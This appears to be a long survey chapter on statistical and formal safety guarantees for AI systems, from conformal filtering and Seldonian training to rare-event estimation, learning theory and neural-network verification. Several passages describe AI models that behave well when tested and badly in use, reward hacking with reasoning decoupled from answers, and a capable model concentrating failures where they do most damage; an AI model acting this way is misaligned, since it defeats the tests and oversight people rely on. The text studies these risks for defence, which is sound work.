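For long answers, a filter can remove doubtful claims instead of withholding the whole text. In Mohri and Hashimoto's 2024 method, a language model splits an answer into claims and scores each one, and the filter deletes those that score below a calibrated threshold. An answer counts as a failure if it still contains a false claim after filtering.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with a 5% chance of being false, independently of the rest. Only 60% of such answers contain no false claims. If the filter keeps the five safest claims and each of those has a 2% chance of being false, 90% of the filtered answers contain no false claims, but they lose half the original claims. Mohri and Hashimoto reported that their method guaranteed 80–90% correctness while keeping most of the original output. The filter doesn't check whether the remaining claims still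 answer the question.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies calibration to measures that emphasise the worst answers, such as the average loss over the worst 1%. But the worst 1% of 999 calibration answers is only about ten answers, so a useful bound needs either many more human labels or a less extreme tail.

### Training that can return no solution

**Seldonian algorithms**, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, build the test into training. Philip Thomas and colleagues developed the idea in a preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), and a 2019 article in *Science*. The user writes a function g that is positive for unsafe models and sets a tolerated error probability δ. A typical algorithm then works as follows:

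1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to train a candidate model that seems likely to pass.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper bound on g that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or below, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The second part has to be new to the candidate, because training favours models that happen to look safe on the data it uses.

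Under the theorem, the algorithm returns an unsafe model in at most a fraction δ of runs. Runs that return "No Solution Found" count as safe, so the probability that a returned model is unsafe can be higher than δ. For example, if every candidate is slightly unsafe and δ = 0.1, up to one in ten can pass by luck, and every model the algorithm returns is unsafe. The guarantee no longer holds if a developer keeps training new candidates until one passes.

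Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied this design to language models. Their method trains the candidate much as Safe RLHF does, but constrains the average cost plus a safety margin, so that the candidate is more likely to pass. The final test uses m held-out prompts and computes

average cost + t × (standard deviation)/√m

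where t comes from Student's t-distribution. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and δ = 0.1, the added margin is 0.20. If the limit is zero, a model with an average cost of −0.3 passes and one with −0.2 just fails.

In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and δ = 0.1, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. By the 3/n rule, 30 clean trials bound the failure rate at about 10%, which is only just enough to support the promised 10% limit. The trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent, and the test never had to reject a candidate because all of them passed. In a separate comparison, Chittepu and colleagues trained a larger model once for each of five cost limits. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts and judged their model's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46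 and more harmful on 29.

The t-test is exact only if the sample average has a normal distribution, and this assumption is a poor approximation when a few answers have enormous costs. If one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic, 4,000 test prompts have a 67% chance of producing none. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it requires known limits on the cost. If costs lie between −20 and 20, it raises the margin in the example from 0.20 to 0.68. Widening those limits to allow for catastrophes would raise the margin in proportion.

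*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm certifies only the models it returns and cannot regulate a model that someone else trained. A buyer could still run the safety test on such a model, but would have no procedure for repairing it if the model failed.

### Failures too rare to sample

Testing only one answer per prompt can miss much of the risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

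Angell and colleagues used **importance sampling** to estimate such probabilities with fewer samples. They sampled from a model altered to produce harmful answers more often. To correct for the alteration, they weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

In the three-answer example, suppose an altered policy gives C half the time. Each C then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 50 of 100 samples are C, the estimate is the correct 50 × 0.02/100 = 1%. Its standard error is 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for 100 samples from the base policy. Sampling from the altered policy therefore gives the same precision with about a hundredth as many samples.

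For real models, Angell and colleagues made the altered version by adding a vector to the hidden activations. They matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But harmless-looking changes in wording could change a request's probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to similar prompts. The method can also underestimate the probability if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of harm that the original can produce.

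**Extreme-value extrapolation** uses many prompts to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each prompt's probability p of producing a specified harmful output and found that −log p for the worst prompt tends to follow a power law in the number of prompts. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, then −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and the power law predicts the same proportional fall for each further tenfold increase. The forecast is therefore 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for 100,000.

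The actual method fits the line to the ten highest probabilities. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes they tried, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the log-normal distribution. The forecasts have no guaranteed error rate, and the tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Angell and colleagues have since combined the same theory with their importance-sampling estimates to predict average and worst-case harm on unseen requests.

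The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, studies a more exact version of the problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) examines how often a small transformer would choose a particular next token on random inputs from a known distribution. Wu and Hilton ran about four billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then compared two methods of estimating them. Importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the token. The other method splits each of n recorded activations into two parts and recombines the parts to make n² artificial activations. Importance sampling did better, and both methods beat ordinary sampling.

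That ranking depends on how the estimates are scored. Before scoring them, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the known true probabilities, which a developer would not have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the estimates without that adjustment and found that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens. The activation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it treats the two parts as independent.

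Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates a small probability by multiplying a series of larger ones. It keeps the activations closest to producing the token, makes new variations of them, and repeats. If one in ten survives each of eight rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁸. On models of one and four layers, this did better than the activation method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates were penalised far more heavily, the activation method did better because it tends to overestimate. For a safety audit, a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable even if it is less accurate.

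### When use differs from the test

Suppose a chatbot fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 10% of medical ones. If 1% of test prompts are medical, its failure rate is 0.2%. If a hospital then adopts it and 20% of prompts are medical, its failure rate rises to 2.1%, although the chatbot has not changed.

If the developer knows the new mix, they can give each medical test prompt a weight of 20 and every other prompt a weight of 0.81. This removes the bias, but the 1,000 test prompts then give only about as much statistical information as 215 unweighted ones, because ten of them carry a fifth of the weight. Weighting cannot correct for kinds of prompt that are missing from the test. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) adapts the threshold method to data that are not exchangeable. A cruder correction is to lower the target. If a developer who needs a failure rate of 5% can justify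 assuming that the change in users adds at most two percentage points, they can calibrate for 3%. With 999 prompts, this allows 29 failures instead of 49, so the system has to decline more often.

Attackers are harder to allow for because they choose their prompts after seeing how the system responds. Barrier steering, for example, worked much better against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones. Even at a failure rate of one in 1,000, someone who can make 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound. Developers can limit the number of attempts and recalibrate on new attacks, but these measures inconvenience legitimate users, and recalibration covers only attacks that someone has already found.

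Most large tests rely on another model to judge the answers. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers and makes no other errors, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%. Human checks can correct for this, but the strength of the result then depends on the number of human checks. Suppose a judge passes 3,000 answers, and a person checks 300 of them at random and finds no harm. If the judge's verdicts are trusted, the bound is 0.1%. Without assumptions about the judge's accuracy, only the 300 human checks count, and they give a bound of 1%.

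### Models that behave differently when tested

All these methods assume that the system behaves in use as it did in the test. A model that can recognise a test might behave well during it and badly afterwards. Test prompts and real prompts are then not exchangeable, and the model can pass any number of trials. Developers can make tests more realistic or check a random sample of real conversations. But checking real conversations finds failures only after they have happened, and a model that waits for a rare opportunity could pass these checks too.

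ARC hopes to calculate failure probabilities from a model's weights instead, which would not require observing a failure first. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes ARC's "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that such a calculation can always do at least as well as random sampling.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of 2026 work, describes a method that tracks how random inputs spread out as they pass through a simple neural network. The method first treats the activations at each layer as normally distributed, then corrects for the most important departures from that distribution. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could with the same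 amount of arithmetic, with an error below 30%.

The result covers only untrained networks with random weights. Training can make other departures from the normal shape much more important, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects its method to need extra information about which ones to track, which it plans to gather by monitoring training. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, ARC would also need a mathematical description of real users' prompts and a function that identifies catastrophic outcomes. The researcher considers it reasonable to learn users' habits from samples because nobody has optimised those habits to deceive a tester, whereas training may have optimised the model's weights to do so.

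## Predicting behaviour beyond the training data

Every estimate of a system's failure rate depends on a description of the inputs the system will receive. Many functions fit the same training data but differ on other inputs, so the system's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on which function it has learned. An **inductive bias** is a training procedure's tendency to arrive at some of these functions rather than others. It comes from choices such as the network's architecture and the training algorithm.

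*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) studies a small example that Li and colleagues introduced in 2025. A transformer learns to classify strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly formed. The training data leave out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in a wrong order, such as "))((". Two rules then fit the data perfectly but disagree on all the omitted strings. The *nested* rule accepts only properly nested strings, while the *equal-count* rule accepts any string with equal numbers of each bracket. Li and colleagues found that separately trained models cluster around one rule or the other, in proportions that depend on the architecture, regularisation and random starting values.

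### Learning the wrong goal

In **goal misgeneralisation**, a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In the best-known case, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. This differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct throughout, but the training levels did not distinguish between reaching the coin and reaching the end.

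*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. A lemma in the paper states that training in such an environment may produce an agent that optimises the wrong goal on other distributions. The lemma does not establish how often this happens.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment that produced this failure in language models. The experiment rewarded models for correct answers to questions whose correct option was always A. The reward was right for every training question, but the models learned to choose by position. Their written reasoning also became inconsistent with their final answers, and the change appeared on data from outside the training domain.

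More varied training helps if the two goals require different behaviour in some of the situations. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in one CoinRun level out of 10,000. An agent that ignores it then loses at most 0.0001 coins per level on average, too little for ordinary training to correct reliably. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising the worst expected regret instead. An agent that runs past the coin has a regret of one coin on the rare level, and this regret counts in full however rare the level is. The paper proves that ideal training of this kind prevents goal misgeneralisation in the situations it models. Current methods still fail sometimes, though less often than ordinary training, and they need a training environment that can produce the rare levels.

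### Generalisation bounds

In learning theory, **uniform convergence** bounds the gap between training error and true error (the error on fresh draws from the same distribution) for every candidate rule at once, so the bound holds for whichever rule training selects. If there are N rules, errors lie between 0 and 1, and the m examples are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule satisfies

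true error ≤ training error + √[(log N + log(1/δ))/(2m)]

A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(16 billion) rules, so log N is about 11 billion. Bringing the gap below 0.1 would take about 550 billion independent examples. Classical bounds for infinite classes replace log N with other measures of the class's richness, such as the VC dimension. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that these bounds are often *vacuous* for large language models, meaning that the error they guarantee is no better than guessing.

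**PAC-Bayes** bounds do not treat all rules alike. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a probability distribution P over rules. Training then produces a distribution Q, which may be concentrated on a single rule. In one standard form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_Q[true error] ≤ E_Q[training error] + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(2√m/δ))/(2m)]

- The left-hand side is the average error, on fresh data, of a rule drawn from Q.
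- The first term on the right is the average error of such a rule on the training data.
- KL(Q‖P) is the price of moving away from P. It is small if training arrives at rules that P already favoured.
- The logarithm with δ pays for confidence, and grows very slowly as δ shrinks.
- More examples, m, make the whole square root smaller.

If training returns a single rule h from a discrete list, the KL divergence is log(1/P(h)). The analyst can choose P to give a rule that compresses to k bits a probability of about 2^(−k), which makes the divergence about 0.69k. For a 1,000-bit rule at 95% confidence, the bound on the gap is 0.19 with 10,000 examples and 0.019 with a million. The bound is valid for any P chosen in advance, but useful only if P matches the inductive bias of the training procedure.

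Researchers first obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models by compressing them severely. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treated whole documents as the independent examples. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), those bounds were non-vacuous only for compressed variants of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. The later paper counts tokens instead of documents and reports non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

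Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies. Typically, the training loss is about 2 nats per token and their bound on the expected loss is about 3.8, while random guessing among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to choosing among about 45. The bound is therefore far from vacuous but still loose. It improves as models grow, at least across the Pythia family of open models, on which Finzi and colleagues evaluated it.

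The guarantee applies to a compressed version of the model with slightly smoothed predictions. It covers only the next token in contexts from the training text, so it does not establish how well the model writes whole answers. Even a perfectly tight bound would assume that new data come from the training distribution. In the bracket task, both rules have zero true error on that distribution, but one misclassifies every string omitted from it.

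### When the distribution changes

Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound in 2010 that allows the distribution to change. For every rule h in a class,

error in use ≤ error in training + D + e\*

Any two rules in the class disagree at some rate in use and at some rate on the training distribution. D is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of rules. The last term, e\*, is the smallest sum of training error and error in use that any single rule in the class achieves.

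The proof compares h with the rule h\* that achieves this smallest total. Whenever h is wrong in use, either h\* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. They disagree in use at most D more often than in training, and whenever they disagree in training, at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

A developer can estimate the training error from labelled data. Estimating D requires no labels, but it needs examples from actual use, which do not exist before deployment. Measuring e\* is harder because it also requires correct answers for those examples. The same difficulty applies to reward-model coverage and the reweighting of test prompts, discussed in earlier sections.

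Suppose the class contains only the nested and equal-count rules, and 30% of the strings in use are of the kind omitted from training. The rules never disagree in training and disagree on 30% of strings in use, so D is 0.3. The nested rule is always right, so e\* is zero. The bound is therefore 30% for both rules. The equal-count rule does have an error of 30%, while the nested rule has none. The bound correctly limits the error of the worse rule, but it cannot help to predict which rule training will produce.

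### Singular learning theory

**Singular learning theory**, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, addresses that question for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings instead of choosing one. It starts from a prior and multiplies the weight of each setting by the probability that setting assigns to the data, which gives the posterior distribution. The multiplying factor is exp(−nL), where L is the average loss over n examples, measured as negative log-probability.

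Many parameter settings of a neural network compute the same function. For example, if a network multiplies two weights together, doubling one and halving the other leaves the function unchanged. Settings with this kind of freedom are *degenerate*. A more degenerate solution occupies more of the parameter space, so it has a higher posterior probability than a less degenerate one with the same loss.

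The **learning coefficient** λ measures this freedom. Near a solution, the settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by less than ε occupy a volume that shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. If a model has two parameters, u and v, and the excess loss is u² + v², these settings form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses the example of an excess loss of (u + v)², where changes in u and v can cancel out. The settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. When the data fix all d parameters of a model, λ is d/2, and any freedom lowers it.

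After n examples, most of the posterior weight near a solution lies on settings with an excess loss of about 1/n or less. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), so the solution's total weight is roughly exp(−nL) × n^(−λ), or exp(−F) with

F = nL + λ log n

F is called the **free energy**, and the posterior gives the most weight to the solution with the lowest F. The formula, which omits smaller terms, balances fit against simplicity, as a PAC-Bayes bound does, and the two notions of simplicity are related. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that the learning coefficient governs how many extra bits a certain code needs when it uses a model to describe data.

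Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.010 and λ = 10, and an exact one has zero loss and λ = 50.

| Examples n | F, simple | F, exact | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 | 345 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 192 | 461 | Simple |
| 40,000 | 506 | 530 | Simple |
| 50,000 | 608 | 541 | Exact |
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 576 | Exact |

The two are equal when 0.010n = 40 log n, at about 43,000 examples, and the change there is abrupt. At 40,000 examples the odds favour the simple solution by more than ten billion to one, and at 50,000 they favour the exact one even more heavily. A developer who tested the learner at 40,000 examples would see no sign of the coming change.

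If two solutions have the same loss, more data never reverses the preference for the one with the lower coefficient, λ. After n examples, the odds in its favour are roughly n raised to the difference in λ, so a difference of 1 gives odds of about 10,000 to one after 10,000 examples. The formula does not guarantee that the safer solution is the simpler one.

Mathematicians know exact coefficients for only a few kinds of network. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) lists values for a tiny network that must store six features in two dimensions. One solution arranges five features as a pentagon, with a loss of 0.069 and λ = 7. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with a loss of 0.048 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon fixes three more parameters, each of which adds ½ to λ. According to the formula, the hexagon overtakes the pentagon at about 450 examples,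 though the omitted terms may matter with so few.

For larger networks, researchers estimate a **local learning coefficient** around the trained parameters. They run gradient descent with added noise to sample nearby parameter settings, and measure how much the loss rises on average. A small rise indicates that the parameters can change a lot with little effect on the loss.

### Predictions in trained models

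Wang and Murfet tested whether the theory could change which bracket rule a network learns. They used **susceptibilities**, which measure how the average of some quantity φ over nearby parameter settings would respond if one training example x had more weight:

χ = −Cov[φ, ℓₓ − L]

Here ℓₓ is the loss on x, and the covariance is over the nearby settings. If φ tends to be high where the loss on x is high, giving x more weight shifts the posterior away from those settings and lowers the average of φ.

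With φ chosen to reflect the learning coefficient, Wang and Murfet looked for strings that would raise one rule's coefficient more than the other's. "Almost nested" strings, which are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, raised the nested rule's coefficient. "Almost equal" strings seemed likely to raise the equal-count rule's coefficient. They added each kind to the training data in turn and trained 100 new models on each version. Both rules still classified every training string correctly.

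| Training data | Average accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

Both changes had effects in the predicted direction, and the first eliminated the nested rule entirely. But the explanation was only half right, because the "almost equal" strings lowered the coefficients of both rules instead of raising one, and the nested rule's fell further. In a separate test on a 3-million-parameter language model, Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to reweight tokens that continue a repeated phrase. Removing these tokens from the loss almost completely prevented the model from forming the attention heads that copy repeated text, and giving the tokens more weight made the heads form sooner.

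In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model that preferred long and heavily formatted answers. They computed a weight for each of 74,508 training comparisons and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on difficult comparisons, where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the right answer had the more elaborate style, so overall accuracy barely changed. The same weights raised accuracy on the difficult comparisons by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model of the same family and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in a model with a different architecture.

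The intervention also unintentionally lowered accuracy by 44 points in the easy comparisons on safety questions that a chatbot should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a much longer answer was preferred to a short refusal. Restoring the normal weights of those pairs reduced the fall to 13 points. The method therefore helped explain the problem, but only after retraining had revealed it. The intervention was also far too large for the linear approximation behind susceptibilities, so the researchers used the theory to choose its direction and found a suitable strength by trial. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors.

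Ji and colleagues carried out a more critical test on the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. Without using learning coefficients, they identified 26 components that the model uses to match brackets. They then estimated a coefficient for each of the model's 144 components and compared it with the effect of switching that component off. The rank correlation was 0.64 on artificial bracket strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the components involved. During training, changes in the curvature of the loss around a component had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of switching it off, but much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model.

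Ji and colleagues also found that the usual noisy sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which was far enough to change the model's predictions. The resulting estimates may therefore not describe the solution that training found. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, the estimates reflected almost only ordinary curvature, which researchers can measure without singular learning theory.

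### Forecasting unsafe generalisation

*Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, poses questions that go well beyond what these experiments have shown. They include whether learning coefficients measured during training can predict when a model's capabilities or honesty will change suddenly, which training conditions lead to deceptive rather than helpful behaviour, and how quickly further training makes a model forget its safety constraints. The institute complains that most current explanations of failures on unfamiliar inputs are "post-hoc stories" rather than quantitative theories that could have predicted the failures.

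The bracket experiment is the best evidence that such forecasts are possible. Wang and Murfet chose the extra strings before retraining, and adding them changed the models' behaviour on inputs that the training data never included. Ordinary validation could not have predicted this, because both rules score perfectly on the training distribution. But Wang and Murfet already knew both rules and had trained models that followed each of them. A developer worried about an unknown goal has no such model, and so cannot measure its learning coefficient. For a language model, the unsafe alternative might behave well in every situation that resembles training, and the main difficulty would be finding it.

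A second difficulty is that the theory describes Bayesian learning, while developers use gradient descent. Bayesian learning is the best understood method for singular models, according to *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024). Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between the two remains a hypothesis. They count their results as evidence for it, but their data also give some reason for doubt. Both bracket rules have zero training loss, so the posterior should strongly favour one of them unless their coefficients are nearly equal. Yet on the original data, some training runs produced one rule and some the other, depending on the random seed and the order of the examples. The coefficients may therefore predict how a change in the data affects the share of runs that produce each rule better than they predict the result of a single run, and a developer usually has only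 one run of a large model.

Some researchers study the question without a theory of this kind. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as the problem of predicting an agent's behaviour in new environments from a description of its training. The study covers more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It may find regularities that a theory could later explain, but it uses reinforcement learning agents, so its results may not apply to large language models.

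UK AISI's alignment team favours singular learning theory partly because classical proofs that training converges to a near-optimal solution require a convex problem, and training a neural network is not one. Even with a better theory, UK AISI expects guarantees of the form "correct in all but a fraction ε of cases". Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random draws from the data distribution. If ε is 0.1%, a million answers may contain 1,000 failures, most of them harmless if they occur at random. A sufficiently capable model could instead concentrate its failures in the 1,000 cases where they would do the most damage.

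## Proving properties of a whole system

A capable model could concentrate its failures where they do the most damage, and a proof that covers every case would rule those failures out. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of the riskiest AI systems should have to supply such a proof, or at least a reliable upper bound on the probability of harm. They cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory has since cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

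A guarantee of this kind has three components:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including whatever the designers are unsure of.
- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** is a procedure that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, for the given specification and world model.

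Without a world model, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. Most harm depends on what happens after the output.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing is at level 1 or 2. They want at least level 8, an automated search that quantifies how much of the input space remains unchecked. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that nobody could follow. An AI system can therefore search for the proof without having to be trusted.

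### A shuttle behind a human driver

One example is an automated car. Its specification is a ranked set of driving rules, and its world model is a set of scenarios that covers roads, weather and the behaviour of other road users. While the car drives, monitors check that it is still in one of those scenarios. If it is not, a backup controller takes over and follows a smaller set of core rules.

A much simpler vehicle is enough to show how the components fit together. Suppose a driverless shuttle follows a car with a human driver. Once a second, the shuttle reads the gap g in metres and sets its speed v for the next second.

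*World model.* The driver ahead may stop instantly or speed away at any moment, but never reverses. The shuttle changes speed instantly. Its sensor measures the gap exactly up to 50 metres and reports any longer gap as 50 metres.

*Safety specification.* The gap never falls below 2 metres.

*AI system.* A neural network with two ReLU units chooses the speed. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. With h₁ = ReLU(g − 8) and h₂ = ReLU(g − 12), the speed in metres per second is

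v = 2h₁ − 2h₂

The shuttle waits until the gap is 8 metres, reaches 8 metres per second at a gap of 12, and goes no faster.

The world model gives a set of things the driver might do, without assigning them probabilities. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for modelling people, whose behaviour is too complex to predict accurately.

In the worst case the car ahead stops dead, and the gap one second later is

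s = g − v = g − 2h₁ + 2h₂

The verifier has to show that s is at least 2 for every g from 2 to 50. Beyond 50 metres the shuttle moves at 8 metres per second, so the gap stays above 42. By induction, a shuttle that starts at least 2 metres behind the car then always stays at least 2 metres behind it.

### Bounding and branching

The simplest method passes an interval through the network. If g lies between 2 and 50, h₁ lies between 0 and 42 and h₂ between 0 and 38. This gives a lower bound on s of 2 − 84 + 0 = −82, which is too low to prove the property. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest gap with the largest h₁, even though h₁ is zero when the gap is small.

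**Linear bound propagation** keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. On this range, h₁ is never above the straight line 0.875(g − 2), which joins its two end points. For h₂ the verifier needs a line that is never above the unit's output, and any line a(g − 12) with a between 0 and 1 will do. Substituting both lines gives

s ≥ (2a − 0.75)g + 3.5 − 24a

The best choice is a = 0.375, which removes g and leaves s ≥ −5.5. This bound is far better than −82 but still not enough.

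The verifier then branches by splitting the range at the points where a unit switches on. Within each part, the network is exactly linear.

| Gap g | h₁ | h₂ | s | Lowest s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | off | off | g | 2 |
| 8 to 12 | on | off | 16 − g | 4 |
| 12 to 50 | on | on | g − 8 | 4 |

The lowest value is 2, so the specification holds. If it had required 5 metres, the verifier would have found a counterexample at g = 12, where the gap can shrink to 4.

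Two units needed three cases, but a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns. A practical verifier therefore splits one unit at a time, recomputes the bounds, and drops every branch where the bounds already prove the property. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, does this on graphics processors and uses gradient ascent to choose slopes such as a.

### How much the shuttle's proof covers

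The proof still holds with some errors in the world model. If the sensor overestimates the gap by up to 2 metres, the worst case is a true gap of 10 metres that the sensor reads as 12. The shuttle then covers 8 metres and stops exactly 2 metres behind the car.

A sensor that misses the car is a bigger problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that designers can state a rule such as "no collision" for the whole vehicle even if they cannot define what it means for a camera system to recognise a car correctly. This makes the specification easier to write, but the proof still needs a limit on how often recognition fails. By their formula, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the shuttle, an ε of one in a million per second guarantees a probability of only 97.2% over an eight-hour day.

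The world model does not include cyclists, and a cyclist who pulls in one metre ahead of the shuttle violates the specification immediately. A monitor might detect this, but by then the backup controller can only limit the damage.

### Networks that verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers at an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems, each with a time limit. A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

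| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | Lyapunov stability within a given region |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | Suitable turn advice over a range of positions and speeds |
| Predictor of power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | Violations of grid limits stay within a tolerance |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if pixel values change by up to 1/255 |
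| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label if between one and all 150,528 pixel values change |

The largest of these, VGGNet-16, comes from a 2022 benchmark and was also in the 2025 contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Llama2-7B, a small language model by current standards, has about 50 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16. The vision transformers are a fairer comparison because language models are transformers too, and Llama2-7B is about 90,000 times their size.

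The properties are also much narrower than a chatbot's developer would want. Most of the image problems concern small changes to a single picture, whereas a specification for a chatbot would have to cover every prompt. The benchmark closest to a chatbot, safeNLP, uses sentences such as requests for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier must show that a classifier with 4,000 parameters assigns the same label throughout the smallest box that contains them. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box.

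Some training methods can make networks easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, used such methods to train six image classifiers and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. It finished 95% of them, though 14% of the problems for one classifier timed out. A different classifier labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% that the label was correct and would stay the same when pixel values changed by up to 2/255.

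Verifiers can have bugs too. Vibecheck, which came second, is largely the work of an AI programming assistant that its developers directed for two months. The organisers include problems with known answers to catch unsound tools. Many verifiers produce proofs that assume exact real numbers, but computers round. A proof with almost no margin, like the shuttle's, may therefore fail for the program that runs.

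Most of these problems are open-loop, meaning they concern a network's output for a given set of inputs. The shuttle's specification is closed-loop, because each speed affects the next gap. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a sister competition for closed-loop systems.

### What complexity theory rules out

Deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network violate a property is NP-complete. A proposed violation is quick to check, but a method that quickly found violations in every network could also be used to solve many other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast general solution.

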